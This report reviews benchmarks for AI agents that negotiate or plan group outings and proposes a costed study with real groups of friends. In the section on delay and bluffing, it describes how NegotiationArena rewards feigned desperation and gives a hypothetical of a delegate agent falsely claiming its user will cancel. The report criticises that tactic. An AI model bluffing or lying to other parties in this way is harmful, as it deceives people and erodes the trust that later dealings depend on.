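In the table, "only to others" means that agents may mislead one another, but each has access to its own side's true preferences. The table includes Project Swap, Anthropic's book market, for contrast because real people took part.

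| Test | Parties | Preferences | Interests conflict? | Group score? | Users | Can users misreport? | Does the relationship continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Deliberation | 6 | Given | Yes | Yes | Simulated | Only to others | No |
| NegotiationArena | 2 | Given | Yes | No | Simulated | Only to others | No |
| TERMS-Bench | 2 | Given | Yes | Deal rate | Simulated | Only to others | No |
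| AgoraBench | 2 | Given | Yes | Deal rate | Simulated | Only to others | No |
| PrefBench | 2 | Seller's given, buyer's hidden | Yes | Deal rate | Simulated | No | No |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 2 | Given | Yes | Deal rate | Simulated | Only to others | No |
| CooperBench | 2 | Shared task | No | Joint success | None | No | No |
| PeopleJoin | 1, plus colleagues | One user's request | No | No | Simulated | No | No |
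| GroupTravelBench | 2 to 6 | Mostly elicited | Usually | Yes | Simulated | No | No |
| MAMUBench | 4 to 52 | Stated in requests | Yes | In some tasks | Simulated | No | No |
| Muses-Bench | 2 to 10 | Stated or elicited | Yes | No | Simulated | About permissions | No |
| Project Swap | Many, trading books | Elicited | Partly | Yes | Real | Yes | They are colleagues |

Every benchmark here with more than two users in conflict uses simulated people. None of the benchmarks lets users lie to their own agent about their tastes, and none follows a group from one plan to the next.

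### Good bargaining with the wrong preferences

A test that supplies the preferences can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a developer gives two shared agents the friends' true utilities and scores their choices by the Nash product. The first agent always picks Coast and averages 216. The second picks Coast in eight runs out of ten and Lake in the other two, and averages 202.8, so the developer releases the first agent.

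In real use, both agents have to interview people to learn their preferences. The second agent learns everyone's preferences correctly and still averages 202.8. Half the time, the first agent overestimates how much Chloe likes the city and books it, so its average falls to 153. The developer released the worse agent because the test measured only what happens after the interview.

In TERMS-Bench and PrefBench, the agent has to guess the other side's limit but knows its own side's exactly. These two-party benchmarks therefore don't test whether an agent can learn the preferences of the person it represents, which is a different skill. Chloe's delegate might be excellent at working out from Ana's offers how much Ana wants the city, yet never discover that Chloe hates crowds.

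If the users in a benchmark can't misreport their preferences, developers can't tell which rules for settling conflicts would still work well once people learn to influence the result by misreporting.

### A deal is not a good plan

The deal rate is a reasonable group score for haggling over a price, because the price only divides the gain between buyer and seller, while a missed deal loses all of it. The broken bike in Project Deal is an example.

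One side's profit can therefore be a misleading guide to how well both sides do. The language models in PrefBench earned less than half as much as the simple program, but much of what they gave up may have gone to the buyers. If the program's higher prices drove some buyers away, the models could have produced the larger combined gain. That depends on how often the models sold below cost to buyers who valued the options at less than cost, which the rules allowed. Profit is the right score for Lei's aim of testing sellers, but it doesn't show that a market full of these models would be worse for everybody.

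The deal rate is much less informative for a joint plan. An agent that always proposed Park, the dominated plan, would have a perfect deal rate, since all three friends prefer it to staying home. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Davidson and others in which models made this kind of mistake, often accepting dominated offers when negotiating over several issues.

### Groups that nobody can leave

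Two-party tests usually let a participant leave without a deal. AgoraBench has an action for quitting, and TERMS-Bench includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, so an agent that makes a deal in one of them has failed. Group tests lack this option. In GroupTravelBench, users can't refuse the final plan, so the benchmark can't detect when an agent should have told a group not to travel together.

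Leaving is also more complicated in a group, because the others can carry on. Suppose Chloe values a weekend alone at 2 and the city trip at 1. If an agent proposes City, a benchmark that doesn't let people leave gives it a total of 20. But Chloe would stay home, Ana and Ben would go without her, and the weekend would no longer do what all three wanted. The score would still lead a developer to conclude that the sum rule works well for friends.

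None of the group benchmarks in the table lets some members split off and make their own plan. Adding this option would give agents a reason to learn each user's true fallback, which is needed to calculate the Nash product.

### Delay, bluffing and the next trip

Benchmarks that assume patient users hide the cost of long negotiations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated 9,840 supply contracts in which the buyer knew the demand for a product and the seller didn't. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring the cost of delay, captured 95.4% of the largest possible gain. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical benchmark, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of that gain.

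The study also separates how much the user loses from delay from how patient the prompt tells the agent to be. The patience setting accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain. If a test compares two models with different patience settings, one could therefore appear better at bargaining only because its prompt told it to wait longer. The best setting varied with the model and whether it was buying or selling.

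People planning a trip usually have less patience for questions than a procurement department does. If simulated users answer the twentieth question as willingly as the first, agents that ask too many questions will score better than they should.

One-off tests can also reward tactics that damage later negotiations. In NegotiationArena, pretending to be desperate counts as good play if it wins. If Chloe's delegate falsely claims she'll cancel unless they go to the lake, the group may go there this time. But if she later really can't afford a trip, Ana and Ben may not believe her.

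*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the study of over 180,000 negotiations in which warm agents did well, partly addresses this. It scores both the deal and *subjective value*, negotiation researchers' term for how people feel about the result, the process and the other side. Subjective value is a better guide to future dealings than price alone. But when AI agents negotiate with each other, no person has feelings to report, so the score depends on a model's answers.

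Plans can also change before anyone carries them out. Suppose two agents book a hotel on the coast, and the hotel cancels on Thursday. One agent had recorded that Chloe wants quiet and Ben wants somewhere to swim, so it finds a nearby village with a pool. The other had recorded only three sets of scores for four trips and has to start again. A benchmark that stops when the agent submits a plan would give both agents the same score.

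### What simplified tests do well

Each of these simplifications has a purpose. When designers set the payoffs, they know exactly how good a result is without having to interpret a satisfaction survey. They can also repeat a negotiation with one thing changed, which is impossible with people because they remember the first attempt.

TERMS-Bench makes good use of this control. Its counterpart is a program with a hidden price limit, level of urgency and bargaining stance. Zhang and colleagues calculate the best possible strategy against it, then run the same model with three amounts of information. First it has to infer the hidden facts from offers and messages. Then it receives the correct probabilities for them. Finally it learns the facts themselves. The differences show where the agent lost value:

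$$U^{*} - U_{\text{own}} = (U_{\text{prob}} - U_{\text{own}}) + (U_{\text{facts}} - U_{\text{prob}}) + (U^{*} - U_{\text{facts}})$$

Suppose the best strategy earns 80, and the agent earns 50 on its own, 60 when given the correct probabilities and 65 when given the facts. It loses 10 by drawing poor conclusions from what it hears, 5 because some facts remain uncertain, and 15 because it bargains badly even with the facts. A developer should then improve its bargaining before its ability to read the other side. A test with real people could hardly separate these losses, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for a real person's limits.

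Using a fixed program as the counterpart also removes a confusion that arises when models negotiate with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the company that made each model was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than the models' capability ranking. An agent can thus look strong or weak depending on whom it faces. However, a good score against one fixed counterpart may not carry over to others. TERMS-Bench reduces this risk by using six kinds of counterpart, including a noisy one and a hostile one.

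Simulation also makes large samples practical. *PieArena* (2026), which compares language-model agents with business students, has 167 negotiation sessions with people and more than 25,000 transcripts from agents. Testing whether a small change to a prompt helps usually requires the larger sample.

### How closely simulated users match people

Simulation is useful only if simulated people behave enough like real ones. Most of the evidence comes from bargaining, and it suggests that models can match people's results without behaving like them.

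*LLM Rationalis?* compares human negotiators with four leading models, using free conversation in some tests and only numerical offers in others, and includes six situations in which one side has more power. People adapted smoothly to the situation and worked out their opponent's position. The models started at the extremes of the range where agreement was possible and aimed for fixed points, whatever their leverage. The study found no improvement with better models, though that may not hold for newer ones.

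*PieArena* concludes that frontier agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students, but it also finds new differences in behaviour. This fits the results of Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, in which people and GPT-4o made quite different trades but captured similar shares of the possible gain. Oh and colleagues saw stranger behaviour in one small, older model. As a buyer, it lowered its offer from $480 to $475 and then $450, before going back to $480 and agreeing.

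These differences matter for a group planner because it has to infer what its users want from what they say. A simulated Chloe might get the same average result as the real one but insist on the lake where the real Chloe would say "sounds good" to another plan. An agent that takes every statement at face value would do well with the simulated Chloe but badly with the real one.

Scores from simulated groups are therefore poor predictors of real groups' satisfaction. They may still rank agents correctly if unrealistic users help or hurt every agent about equally, but this is less likely when agents use different methods. In *GroupTravelBench*, for example, an agent that treats silence as consent has an advantage it would lose with real friends. The choice of simulator also matters, as it did in Yang and colleagues' scheduling test.

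None of these studies tested the same group-planning agent with both real friends and simulated copies of them, which would be the most direct check.

### A test with real outings

Researchers could run that check, and close most of the other gaps, by paying for real outings cheap enough to repeat. Suppose they recruit 60 groups of three friends and offer each group three outings over three months, worth €40 per person. The options might include a restaurant, a concert, a boat trip and a climbing lesson. Each group plans one outing by itself, one with a shared agent and one with delegates, in random order.

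Before each outing, the friends privately rank eight options and answer questions about gambles between them, like the one that compared the city with a 60% chance of the coast. The fallback is to stay home with €20 in cash. The agents never see the rankings or answers, so they have to find out what people want. Because there are only eight options and the researchers know everyone's preferences, they can still calculate the best plan exactly under any rule.

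To give the friends a reason to answer the private questions honestly, the researchers could draw a member's name and one of that person's answers in one group in ten, and book what that answer implies instead of the agent's plan. Nobody can then gain by lying about their preferences, as is also true when a name is drawn to choose the trip.

| Gap | What the test adds | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
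| Preferences supplied as numbers | Agents have to interview people | Value lost through missing preferences |
| Honest users | People can tell the agent anything | Differences between private answers and what the agent heard |
| Nobody can leave | Each person can take the €20, and the others can still go | Who drops out, and who goes but would have preferred the cash |
| Endless patience | Real people with other things to do | Minutes spent and questions left unanswered |
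| Plans never change | Half of the first choices become unavailable the day before | Value of the new plan compared with the best remaining option |
| No later dealings | Three outings with the same friends | Whether the same person does worst each time |

The researchers would report each person's gain over the cash, along with the group's total gain, Nash product and lowest gain. A week after each outing, they would privately ask each friend which of the eight options they would choose now. If Chloe's answer differs from the one she gave before the outing, either she learned something about the boat trip or the original questions measured her tastes badly.

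After the third outing, the groups would learn how well each way of planning had done and choose one for a fourth outing. One group in six would get that outing. The experiments with advisers and delegates did not include such an informed choice with something at stake.

The direct costs are moderate, at €36,300 before staff and computing. Three outings for 180 people come to €21,600, paying everyone €15 an hour for five hours adds €13,500, and the fourth outings add €1,200. If the difference between two ways of planning typically varied by 25 points from group to group on a 100-point scale, a test with 60 groups would detect an average difference of about 9 points four times out of five. It would often miss smaller differences.

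The researchers could then build simulated copies of the friends from their private answers and replay each of the 120 agent-planned outings 20 times, much as Anthropic reran its book markets. This might be expensive. MAMUBench uses about 46 million tokens per scenario when its delegates run on Opus 5. Even at a tenth of that, 2,400 replays would use about 11 billion tokens and cost about €11,000 at an assumed price of €1 per million.

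The replays would show whether simulated friends rank the shared agent and the delegates in the same order as real friends do, and by a similar margin. If so, developers could test later models on simulated groups and only occasionally on real ones. If not, developers could compare the paired conversations to find where the simulated friends behaved differently, for example by refusing to go to a concert that the real person had agreed to for a friend's sake.
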